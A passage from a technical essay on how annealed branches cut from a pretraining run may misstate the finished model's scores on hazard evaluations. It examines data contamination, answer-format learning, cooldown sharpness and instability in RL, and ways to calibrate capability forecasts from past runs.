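| Early post-training examples | Overstated, apart from any gain in format | Not overstated | Not overstated |

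The table shows each gain separately and doesn't account for what the finished model has yet to learn. The gain from leaked questions is the only one that misleads the developer whatever the target, because remembering test answers doesn't help anyone cause harm.

### New skills, and whether size protects a model from this error

Ettinger and colleagues ran short cooldowns, called microanneals, to measure what a single dataset contributes. They typically drew half of the tokens from the new dataset and half from the web, and compared the result with a cooldown on web text alone. Both models went through a cooldown, so the difference comes from the data. In one pair of 5-billion-token runs, adding examples of mathematical and programming reasoning raised GSM8K scores from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval scores from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects,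 from 55.2 to 53.7.

Some of that gain may come from learning how answers should look. Another of the team's datasets provides better evidence of real skill. It consists of new problems modeled on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, 100 for each, with solutions and discussions of them. After a cooldown that was half this data, scores rose by 13.2 points on MATH and by 13.9 on GSM8K, which the team hadn't used as a model. (The comparison here is with the checkpoint before the cooldown, so part of both gains comes from the lower learning rate.)

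The best-known evidence that anneal data doesn't inflate large models' scores comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta annealed two models on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, the practice problems published alongside each benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K's held-out problems and by 6.4% on MATH's, while the 405-billion-parameter model's improvement was negligible. Meta suggested that its largest model already reasoned well enough to do without practice problems. If that's right, anneal data should hardly affect a frontier branch, and overstatement is mainly a problem for small models.

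The large model may also have had little left to gain on GSM8K, where its post-trained version scores 96.8. This explanation is weaker for MATH, where the post-trained version scores only 73.8. Bergsma and colleagues offer another explanation. They note that the 405-billion-parameter model's final anneal lasted just 40 million tokens, or about three training steps, at a learning rate already close to zero. Three such small steps would teach a model of any size almost nothing. Meta's account of the experiment doesn't give the length of the anneal, so this explanation assumes that it matched the one at the end of the production run.

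Other large models have gained a lot from their final stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues collected scores from before and after these stages for several open models, including the 70-billion-parameter K2 V2. *Covenant-72B* (2026) gives before-and-after scores for a much shorter anneal of a 72-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Late-stage tokens | Mathematics average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
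| Olmo 3 7B | 100 billion | 23.5 → 59.8 | 62.3 → 66.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B (one of two runs) | 100 billion | 48.4 → 66.8 | 71.7 → 75.9 |
| K2 V2 70B | 2.7 trillion | 46.1 → 72.8 | 75.2 → 75.6 |
| Covenant-72B | 14.2 billion | Not reported | 62.5 → 67.1 |

These gains combine the effect of the data with that of the falling learning rate, and the amounts of training differ widely. The larger Olmo model gained about half as much in mathematics as the smaller one, so size may offer some protection. But 18 points is a large effect, and Covenant-72B gained 4.6 points on MMLU from an anneal of only 14.2 billion tokens. (Its scores on six other benchmarks moved by less than a point each, some up and some down.)

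How much anneal data raises a model's score probably depends more on how much room the model has left to improve on the test than on the model's size. If so, anneal data could still raise a frontier branch's score on any hazard evaluation where the model isn't already close to the maximum. This is an inference, since the largest model in the table is far smaller than today's frontier models and none of the tests concern hazards.

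### Learning the format can reveal knowledge that was already there

Besides knowing the answer, a model taking a multiple-choice test has to connect it to its letter and print the letter. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, tested ten checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that it had not learned to do this even by the end of pretraining. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the last checkpoint scored 24.7% when it had to give a letter, which is no better than guessing. Three worked examples didn't help. The same checkpoint scored 46.1% when they compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer.

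The researchers then fine-tuned each checkpoint for 1,000 steps on multiple-choice questions from two other datasets, one on science and one on common sense. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint scored 57.9% on ARC-Easy when answering by letter. Its score on a synthetic test of format alone, with four options per question, rose from 31% to 100%. On ARC-Easy and a test of social reasoning, only the scores after fine-tuning rose steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint.

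The fine-tuning probably taught the model little school science, since it ran for 1,000 steps at a very low learning rate. Fine-tuning on the common-sense questions alone raised ARC-Easy only to 35.3%, which seems to suggest that the full fine-tuning did teach some science. But those questions also taught the format less well, with a score of just 67% on the synthetic test, so the comparison is inconclusive.

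Changing the test can have a similar effect without any training. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports that checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model showed an ability to complete analogies earlier in pretraining when they chose between given answers than when they had to produce one.

Some developers add instruction-like examples to their anneal data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes doing so to make models familiar with the evaluation task, and cites Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024), who call the practice "training on the test task" and argue that it confounds comparisons between models. This differs from training on the test's own questions. If two branches have the same knowledge but only one was trained on the format, their scores can be very different, and the higher score is the more accurate one. On a multiple-choice hazard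 evaluation, such a gain corrects an understatement of the branch's capabilities.

The data's format can also lower a score. Ettinger and colleagues added chat transcripts to a microanneal, including the special markers that chat software uses to show where each turn begins and ends. The resulting model printed these markers in its answers, which disrupted the automatic scoring, and it scored 0 on GSM8K. A model trained on the same data without the markers scored 49.43. A hazard tester who saw only the zero would have badly underestimated the model, so it's worth reading a sample of a branch's answers before trusting a low score.

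### Leaked test questions

Leaked questions can raise a score far more than practice with similar ones. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model more and more information about its tests. The model scored 42.95 on MMLU at first, 52.15 after training on the practice sets of all the benchmarks, 56.04 after also training on the exact prompts used in testing, and 96.34 after also training on the test questions themselves.

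On GSM8K, the same steps raised the model's score from 12.96 to 23.88, then 30.17, then 37.60. The last step, leaking the test questions, added 7 points on GSM8K but 40 on MMLU. A likely reason is that a model can memorize the right option more easily than a multi-step arithmetic solution. If this holds more widely, leaks should inflate scores on multiple-choice hazard tests more than on agentic ones.

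Deliberate leaks are an extreme case, but accidental ones can also raise scores. When Ettinger and colleagues searched their mid-training data for benchmark questions, they found entire test sets, many of them inside popular public datasets of instructions and synthetic questions. They ran two matched anneals of 100 billion tokens, one on the original data and one with the matches removed. The leaks had substantially inflated scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and SQuAD, and on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems.

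All of GSM8K's test questions had leaked into the anneal data, yet the model scored higher on the test when trained without them. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing, and Ettinger and colleagues repeat their explanation that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. Finding test questions in the anneal data therefore doesn't show that the score is too high. The drops on the other benchmarks are also hard to interpret, because the team removed practice questions along with test questions, including more than 60,000 from DROP. Some of the lost points may have reflected real skill gained from practice.

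Qin, Xie and colleagues found this problem in some public base models as recently as November 2026. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they gave each of four models a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some of the models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA.

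The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.17 to 68.55 and from first place to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions anyway. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score drops from 100 to 3.66, and its true ability could be almost anywhere in between. The paper also doesn't establish at which stage of pretraining the questions entered the data. Still, a developer could easily run the same check on an annealed branch, although a clean result wouldn't prove that there was no leak.

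If a question leaks into both the cooldown data and the main run, it could help the branch much more than the finished model. The branch has almost no time to forget what it saw in its cooldown, while the main run may have trillions of tokens left. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that models gradually forget leaked questions as they train on other data, and that questions seen early in training inflate scores the least. With enough further training, the effect of even 12 repetitions can disappear. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the forgetting but still found a statistically significant effect for questions repeated 144 times.

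*Data Contamination* (2022) is older evidence against this view. It found that models memorized questions inserted in the last third of pretraining but scored no better on the test as a result, whereas questions inserted early raised scores by up to 17%. The low learning rate late in training may be part of the reason. The result fits the finding of Bergsma and colleagues that the last steps before the learning rate reaches zero leave little trace. But leaks during the Olmo 3 anneal did raise scores, and that experiment resembles an annealed branch much more closely, so it deserves more weight here.

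If test questions leak into the training data of both the branch and the finished model, the branch may correctly predict the finished model's score, but both scores will overstate what the model could do on an unpublished problem. Developers who write their own hazard questions and keep them private avoid most of this risk.

### Post-training data moved earlier

Some developers now put large amounts of post-training data into the anneal. The annealing pool in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) holds 1.26 trillion tokens, 27.8% of them from a collection of SFT-style examples. A model annealed on that pool has in effect already begun post-training.

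Li and colleagues measured the effect of a much smaller amount. They ran two cooldowns of 50,000 steps each from the same stable-phase checkpoint. Both used natural text with an increased share of books, papers and encyclopedias, but in one, instructions made up 7% of the data.

| Benchmark | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
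| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

The GSM8K score more than doubled, and the ARC-Challenge score rose by 17 points. Part of the improvement could come from learning the answer format. Li and colleagues scored ARC-Challenge's science questions in two ways, one of which uses answer letters, and reported the higher result, so a branch that had learned to use letters would have an advantage. Format can't explain all of the improvement, though, because HumanEval requires working programs.

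Ettinger and colleagues found a smaller effect when they ran a 100-billion-token anneal with and without instructions and examples of reasoning. Including them raised the average over their base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7, and the mathematics average from 43.1 to 48.7. The effect was probably smaller because their mixture already contained a lot of mathematics and question-and-answer data from other sources.

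Neither team reports whether the gap between its two models remained after both went through the same SFT. If post-training would have taught the same things anyway, the gap should mostly close. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) provide some evidence in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and from a certain point in each run they mixed in one kind of specialized data. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same tasks and compared their losses.

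Adding code to the pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter model reduced its loss on Python, after fine-tuning on Python, from 2.174 to 1.888. Adding mathematics reduced its loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. Adding a broad collection of instructions changed neither. Specialized data helped when it resembled the fine-tuning task more closely than the web text did, which the researchers measured as a "proximity advantage":

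$$\text{PA}(M \to T) = \text{prox}(M, T) - \text{prox}(\text{C4}, T)$$

Here $M$ is the specialized data, $T$ is the fine-tuning data, C4 is the web text, and prox measures how similar two datasets are in the tokens they use. For the smallest models, the correlation between this number and the improvement after fine-tuning was 0.87.

These results suggest that a branch keeps most of what it learns from code or mathematics, while post-training would have produced much of what it gains from general instructions anyway. The second inference is fairly weak because the instructions made up only 5% of the mixture, the models were tiny, and benchmark scores can change even when the loss does not.

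### If the finished model will train on the same data

The main reply to the overstatement view is that the enrichment isn't a distortion, because the branch is learning some of what the main run will learn later in its own mid-training, usually from data that is at least as rich.

Some evidence suggests that gains from anneal data last. Ettinger and colleagues improved their mid-training mixture over five rounds, and after each round they tested the annealed model before and after SFT. Between the first round and the fifth, the average before SFT rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the average after SFT, on a different set of tests, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. The third round offers weaker support, because it raised the average before SFT by one point but the average after SFT by only 0.1.

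The reply applies only to the finished model. It doesn't help a developer who wants to know what the checkpoint can do today, although someone who stole the weights and had the money and data to anneal them could get the same gains.

It also assumes that the branch's data resembles what the main run will get. If the branch trained on hazardous biology that the developer later filters out of the main run's mid-training data, the branch will overstate the finished model's knowledge. If the main run will train on transcripts of agents using tools and the branch did not, the branch will understate what the finished model can do.

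The same data can have different effects at different points in training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong varied how much code the mixture contained and when they introduced it. A mixture with 80% code gave the best results when it was introduced 12 billion tokens into a 128-billion-token run. When it was introduced at 105 billion, it did substantially worse than a mixture with 10% code. Runs that switched early saw more code in total, which may explain part of their advantage, but not why a larger share of code did worse than a smaller one late in the run. The researchers suggest that models become less adaptable as pretraining goes on. If large models behave the same way, a branch cut early might adapt better to a heavily enriched mixture than the main run will at the end.

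The reply mostly succeeds for forecasting the finished model when the developer has settled the mid-training mixture and anneals the branch on something close to it. But developers often revise the mixture during pretraining, as the Olmo 3 team did, so a branch from the middle of the run may be annealed on data that the finished model is never trained on.

### Two branches from one checkpoint

A developer can measure the effect of the enrichment by running two branches from the same checkpoint, with the same learning-rate curve and number of tokens, one on the ordinary stable-phase mixture and the other on the enriched data. The experiment by Li and colleagues has nearly this design, but both of their branches had extra books and papers, so it isolates only the effect of the instruction data.

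Suppose that an enriched branch scores 42 on a hazard evaluation and the ordinary branch scores 38, so the enrichment adds 4 points. The developer then gives both branches the same small round of SFT, and they score 54 and 53. The gap has shrunk to 1 point, which suggests that about 3 of the original 4 points came from format or early post-training examples. The remaining point could come from new skill or leaked questions. To find out which, the developer can test both branches on newly written questions of the same difficulty, where a leak gives no advantage.

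A difference of 1 point would be too small to interpret in practice. Ettinger and colleagues ran the mid-training of their 32-billion-parameter model twice with different random seeds and got mathematics averages of 66.8 and 65.4. A developer would need to repeat each branch a few times, or use a hazard evaluation with many questions, before drawing strong conclusions from a gap of that size.

The control also at least doubles the cost of a test. Ettinger and colleagues annealed their 7-billion-parameter model regularly during pretraining, but found this too expensive at 32 billion parameters, so they instead averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart. Such an average uses no anneal data, so it could replace the ordinary branch with almost no extra compute. In small models, however, averaging doesn't recover everything that a real cooldown does, so comparing the enriched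 branch with the average would probably overstate the effect of the enrichment.

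## The view that the direction must be measured for each model

A cooldown may change how much a model gains from later training, though both views so far assume it doesn't. If it does, a developer can't simply add one model's post-training gain to another model's branch score, and has to measure the size of the error, and perhaps its sign, for each model.

### What happens when a model skips the cooldown

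Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with and without a cooldown. The models without one kept a constant learning rate to the end, a schedule they call warmup-stable-only. For the others, the rate fell to zero over the last quarter of the run. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same instruction data, trying a range of learning rates for each.

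| Model | Cooldown | Average before SFT | Average after SFT | MMLU after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 58.0 | 54.4 | 35.9 |
| 1B | To zero | 58.5 | 53.1 | 36.7 |
| 8B | None | 66.3 | 55.0 | 42.7 |
| 8B | To zero | 67.1 | 53.6 | 43.7 |

The two averages cover different benchmarks, so only scores in the same column are comparable. At both sizes, the model without a cooldown scored lower before SFT and higher after it. Its lead came from following instructions and avoiding common falsehoods. On MMLU, the cooled models stayed slightly ahead, and MMLU resembles a multiple-choice hazard test more than the other two benchmarks do. (When the researchers trained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens, the uncooled version led on MMLU too.)

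Another of their experiments comes closer to an annealed branch. They took an 8-billion-parameter model from the end of a constant-rate pretraining run and trained two copies on richer mid-training data, lowering the learning rate to zero in the first and keeping it constant in the second. The first copy averaged 64.5 before SFT, compared with 62.4 for the second, but was 2.5 points behind after SFT. A branch can therefore score higher than the checkpoint it came from and still do worse after the same fine-tuning.

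The differences are small, but the constant-rate models did better after SFT in all six settings the team tried. SFT ended with the learning rate at zero, which gave these models a late cooldown. The cooldown probably explains why they caught up with the annealed models, but it leaves their small lead unexplained.

### Why a better-scoring model can respond worse to fine-tuning

Yano and colleagues trace the difference to the sharpness of the loss landscape, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. They measured sharpness by summing the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. The sum was two to three times higher in the cooled models.

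*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li et al., 2026) explains that the learning rate limits the sharpness, or steepest curvature, of the regions where the weights can settle. In plain gradient descent, this limit is about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Halving the rate doubles the limit, so the weights can move into narrower valleys as the cooldown lowers the rate.

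Fine-tuning then moves the weights again. If it shifts them by $\Delta$, the loss on the original pretraining data rises by roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature in the direction of the shift is twice as high, the same shift does twice as much damage to what the model knew before. The cooled model has a lower loss to begin with, but it loses more of that advantage when SFT changes the weights.

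In experiments on 60-million-parameter models, Watts and colleagues found that a cooldown over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning. A cooldown of 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best combination of learning new code and retaining old abilities. The formula usually overestimated the damage, so it is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

They also tested sharpness more directly by giving a 1-billion-parameter model 50 billion tokens of mid-training with an optimizer designed to find flat regions. Before fine-tuning, this model scored 42.9, slightly less than the 43.2 scored by a model with ordinary mid-training. It lost 31% less of its general ability than the ordinary model after fine-tuning on mathematics, but showed no such benefit after fine-tuning on music data. Yano and colleagues found a correlation of −0.709 between sharpness and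 the score after SFT, but they compared only seven schedules, and neither team tested RL.

The effect may partly cancel out when a developer forecasts the finished model, because that model will usually have gone through a cooldown too and its weights will also be in a sharp region. The effect matters more for estimating what a thief could do, because someone who steals a stable-phase checkpoint can fine-tune it without annealing it first. If the results from small models carry over, a developer who fine-tunes only the annealed branch might underestimate the thief's result by 1 to 3 points. SFT added much more than that to most of 801-30B's scores, so sharpness alone would reverse the sign of the error only on tests where post-training adds very little.

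### Evidence that cooldowns treat checkpoints alike

Other experiments suggest that the cooldown's effect is more predictable than this. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of a model with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.0012. After 300 billion tokens, they lowered each rate to zero over another 50 billion. Versions with higher peak rates did worse before the cooldown but gained more from it, so all four finished with almost the same loss. Their averages on nine multiple-choice benchmarks ranged from 62.5 to 64.1.

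The team repeated the comparison after 2 trillion tokens, using the two lowest peak rates and 100 billion tokens of high-quality data for the cooldown. The two models averaged 73.8 and 73.9 on the nine benchmarks. On GSM8K, which was not one of the nine, the model with the higher peak rate scored 2.8 points more. Walsh and colleagues say this needs more study.

This supports using branches to measure a checkpoint's present ability, since the cooldown removed a difference that came only from the learning rate. It doesn't show that the models would have responded equally to post-training. Watts and colleagues found that higher peak learning rates helped their small models retain old abilities during fine-tuning, even when the loss beforehand was worse. Two branches with equal scores could therefore score differently after SFT.

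Cooldowns also tend to preserve the ranking of training choices. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model with different warmup lengths and cut 128 annealed branches from the runs. They ranked the warmup lengths by loss before and after each cooldown. The best length stayed the same in 22 of 30 comparisons, and 202 of 223 pairs kept their order. Where the best length changed, choosing the one that was best before the cooldown raised the loss by less than 0.01.

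This offers some reassurance to a developer choosing between training recipes, though warmup length is a narrow choice. Predicting a score is harder than preserving an order, and a hazard forecast depends on how high the finished model will score. The order also has to hold after post-training, and it largely did not among the later checkpoints of 801-30B.

### When a higher score comes before a collapse in RL

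RL adds further uncertainty. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, put hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters through SFT and then RL on mathematics. In one set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Training a model on the same SFT examples eight times instead of twice raised its score after SFT but lowered its score after RL.

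The effect also depended on the model. Training on more SFT examples raised a Mistral model's scores both before and after RL. The same procedure raised a Qwen3 model's score a lot before RL but left its score after RL about the same. A developer who had relied on SFT gains from one of these models would have made a poor forecast for the other.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on examples of a stronger model solving problems with a code interpreter, then started RL from the checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. The 16-epoch checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the 8-epoch one, but its performance collapsed during RL, while training from the 8-epoch checkpoint stayed stable. The 1-epoch checkpoint also collapsed, apparently because it called the tool often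 before it had learned to use it well.

The 16-pass checkpoint seems to have collapsed because of a mismatch between two programs used in RL. One generates the model's attempts and the other updates the weights, and they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The mismatch was about five times as large for the 16-pass checkpoint as for the 8-pass one. Cheng and colleagues think the model had begun to copy quirks of the stronger model, which made it more likely to produce very improbable tokens. The RL settings also matter, since training became more stable when the team updated the model only on its newest attempts.

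The starting model had already been through post-training, so we can only infer that an annealed branch could fail in the same way. If a developer fine-tunes a branch heavily on tool use and it then collapses during RL, the cause may be the fine-tuning rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

Repeated sampling better indicates whether a model is ready for RL. Kang and colleagues got more accurate forecasts from pass@k with many attempts, and from the loss on reasoning examples that the model hadn't trained on. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a similar result for robot control. Among checkpoints with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k did better after RL. The pattern was less reliable for much earlier checkpoints, so pass@k may not be enough to compare a branch cut at 20% of a run with one cut at 80%.

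An early lead does sometimes last. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with extra mid-training scored 63.2 on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software problems) after SFT, and a model without it scored 61.2. After 20 steps of RL, they scored 63.0 and 60.4. But this was a single run of each, and 20 steps were too few for RL to raise either score.

### Predicting what post-training will add

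A base model usually can't operate the tools in an agentic test, so developers often give it simpler coding tests instead. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) checked how well such tests predict later performance. They compared ten public base models' scores on these tests with the SWE-bench Verified rankings of their post-trained versions. The rank correlation was 0.83 for one test of code completion but −0.39 for HumanEval, so models that scored higher on HumanEval tended to rank lower after post-training.

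The team then built a test from successful attempts by stronger models. They replayed each attempt, ran the task's checks after every change to the code, and found the first change that made the checks pass. They gave the base model everything before this change and let it try to write a working one. With 16 tries per problem, the rank correlation with the post-trained scores rose to 0.988.

The figure may be so high partly because the ten models differ widely in ability. Branches from one run would be closer in ability and harder to rank. The same method could work for cyber evaluations, but only on tasks that some existing model has already completed, so it would give no information about tasks that a new model might be the first to solve.

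*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 post-training runs, most of them by other groups, on two base models with 1.5 billion parameters. It measured how much each run improved the success rate on each problem, rather than the average score. The problems were competition mathematics problems that the base model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts.

Different runs on the same base model improved results on largely the same problems, so the gains from one existing post-trained checkpoint helped predict the gains from a new run, with a correlation of 0.52 on the first base model. Signals from the base model itself, such as how often it already solved a problem or the probability it assigned to a correct solution, reached a correlation of at most 0.36.

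Both figures are somewhat inflated, because Duan calculated every gain by subtracting the same noisy estimate of the base model's success rate. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 for the existing checkpoint and 0.28 for the best base-model signal. On the second base model, they were 0.28 and 0.16. The existing checkpoint was still the better predictor, though even a correlation of 0.37 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

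This suggests a developer can learn more from post-training a branch once than from testing the untrained branch further. But the result probably won't transfer well to another model. On problems that both base models sometimes solved, the correlation between the two models' average gains was only 0.25.

### Measuring the error on a past run

If no general rule gives the size of the error, a developer can estimate it from a model that is already finished. The developer goes back to the saved checkpoints of the old run, cuts annealed branches at several points, and runs the hazard evaluation on each. The developer then gives every branch the full post-training that the finished model received and tests it again. If $b$ is the branch's score, $p$ its score after post-training, and $f$ the finished model's score, then

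$$b - f = -(p-b) - (f-p)$$

The first bracket is the gain from post-training, and the second is the gain from the rest of the run, including the effect of any difference between the branch's anneal data and the final mid-training data. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Branch cut at | Branch score | After full post-training | Finished model | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the run | 20 | 40 | 60 | −40 |
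| 40% | 31 | 47 | 60 | −29 |
| 60% | 36 | 55 | 60 | −24 |
| 80% | 43 | 57 | 60 | −17 |

The errors shrink as the run goes on, so their average would be a poor correction for a branch cut early or late. A straight line fits them well: if $x$ is the percentage of the run completed, the error is about $-46 + 0.37x$. Halfway through a run, the error is about −27.5. If a branch cut halfway through the next run scores 34, the forecast for the finished model is 34 + 27.5 = 61.5.

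The forecast's margin of error comes from the scatter of the measurements around the line. All four lie within about 2 points of it, but with so few measurements the standard 95% prediction interval is about 9 points either way, so the forecast is 52 to 71. If the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at a score of 65, it would be sensible to start building them now.

Even that margin is probably too narrow. All four errors use the same finished score of 60, so if the finished model scored 3 points too low by chance, every error would be off by 3 and the spread wouldn't change. The spread also doesn't reflect how much runs differ from each other. Branches from a second past run would help more than extra branches from the first.

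The gain from post-training might also rise and then fall over a run, rather than follow a straight line. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL helped most when pretraining had included some difficult problems but not many. In that case, RL added more than 22 points to pass@128 on the hardest problems, but added little when pretraining had already covered such problems well. In chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that RL gained little when it started from weakly pretrained checkpoints. The chess experiments give some reason for optimism, because the loss at the end of pretraining predicted the level of play after RL.

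The calibration works only if the developer uses the same cooldown length, type of anneal data and test format for the old and new branches. The format matters because *No Second Run* reports that the ranking of scoring methods changed between checkpoints. Running the two-branch control at one of the cut points would also show how much of the error comes from the anneal data. Each hazard evaluation needs its own correction, since post-training may raise the score on a cyber test by 20 points and on a biology test by 2.

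Post-training every branch is the expensive part, and a developer who needs only the total error can skip it. The extra runs show how much of the gain comes from post-training and how much from the rest of the run, which is useful because the developer may later need to update one estimate without the other.

### Whether an old correction works for a new model

Critics of this approach can point out that developers rarely train two models in the same way. A new model may have more code in its pretraining data, or a new RL method may add far more than the old one did. Kang and colleagues saw models respond differently to the same post-training, and Duan found little agreement between two base models. A correction of −27.5 measured on last year's model could easily be wrong for this year's.

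The developer can reduce this problem by updating the part that changed. If the RL method is new, the developer can apply it to the old branches, since the old checkpoints still exist. If the new method adds 6 points more than the old one did, the correction for a branch cut halfway through the run becomes −33.5, and the forecast in the example rises from 61.5 to 67.5. If the pretraining data has changed, the developer can give one early branch of the new run the full post-training. This measures the post-training gain on the new model, but the developer must still estimate the gain from the rest of the run.

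The developer can also record how far off earlier corrections were. If the correction from the first model was 5 points too small for the second, and the correction from the second was 8 points too small for the third, a margin of 3 points for the fourth would be too narrow. These errors include the effects of changes in data and methods between models, which the spread within one run leaves out.

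The reply is reasonably convincing for gradual changes. It's much weaker when a developer introduces a kind of training that earlier runs didn't include, such as the first large-scale RL on long agentic tasks. Applying the new method to old branches may also underestimate its effect, because an older model may have seen too little relevant data to benefit fully. Since post-training methods generally improve, an outdated correction is more likely to be too small than too large. A developer with only one past run should therefore leave more room above the forecast than below it.

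## Whether knowledge is still forming when a branch is cut

A branch cut halfway through pretraining has trained on only half of the data, so it may lack facts that the finished model will have learned. How many it lacks depends on how much the model learns late in the run. If the model has learned most of the facts by the halfway point, the branch scores low on a test of biology or security knowledge mainly because it can't use what it has learned, and a little fine-tuning should close much of the gap with the finished model. If the model learns many of the facts later, fine-tuning the branch on the test format can't supply them.

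### How researchers follow a fact through training

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. They prompt many checkpoints of one run for the object and record when the model starts to get it right. To estimate how often the training data contained the fact, they count the documents that mention both France and Paris. The estimate is rough because a document can mention both without containing the fact.

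Frequency matters because a single exposure has little lasting effect. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented subjects into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. After each exposure, the probability that the model assigned to the correct words jumped, then declined as training moved on to other text. If $R(t)$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, the decline roughly follows

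$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where $a$ measures the speed of forgetting. The model therefore loses the same share of the original gain each time the number of steps doubles.

A model retains a fact only if the fact appears again in training before the effect of earlier exposures has worn off. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", a gap between exposures beyond which the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They also found that checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about the same amount from each exposure, so models don't get better at learning facts as pretraining goes on. Whether a checkpoint has retained a fact seems to depend on how often and how recently it was exposed to that fact.

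Measured knowledge also depends on how the test asks for it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, using six formats that included open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In 47.9% of cases where the model already gave a fact in one format and could handle a second format for other facts, it still failed to give the fact in the second format when expected. Facts that the model could produce unaided generally appeared in the other formats too, but a correct multiple-choice answer was a poor sign that the model could produce the fact unaided.

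### Common facts settle early

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages on checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. English recall reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely rose over the next 1.5 trillion. Across all the languages, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of recalling it had reached 0.95 by 125 billion tokens and was 0.93 at the last checkpoint. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that the way models represent a fact internally also tracks its frequency in every phase of pretraining.

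On this evidence, a branch cut an eighth of the way through the run would already have nearly all of the knowledge. But the English facts in the test were very common. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a threshold of 108 documents best separated the English facts the model recalled from those it didn't. Predictions based on that threshold were right for 82% of the facts, hardly better than assuming that the model recalled all of them. The published error counts imply that probably fewer than 100 of the 1,197 facts matched fewer than 108 English documents. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about facts that appear only a few dozen times in training.

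Scores on general exams flatten in a similar way. *ZGCM-1* (2026) evaluates 54 checkpoints of one run. The model's MMLU score rose from 48.3 at around 1 trillion tokens to 56.9 at around 2.5 trillion and 59.5 near the end, at 4.2 trillion. The last 1.7 trillion tokens added 2.6 points on MMLU but 7.1 on HumanEval, so a late branch could have nearly all of the finished model's general knowledge and still be worse at programming.

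### Rare facts keep arriving

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) report results in *LMEnt* that seem to contradict this. They labeled mentions of more than 7 million people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on it. The labels let them find the training steps that contained a fact even when the text referred to an entity indirectly, such as by calling a football club "the team". They tested the 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps.

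The model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout, and it learned the largest share in the last interval. It learned 8% of the rarest facts, whose subject and answer appeared together in 1 to 10 passages. It also forgot 5.2% of the most common ones, which appeared in more than 1,000, so frequency isn't the only influence on what a model remembers.

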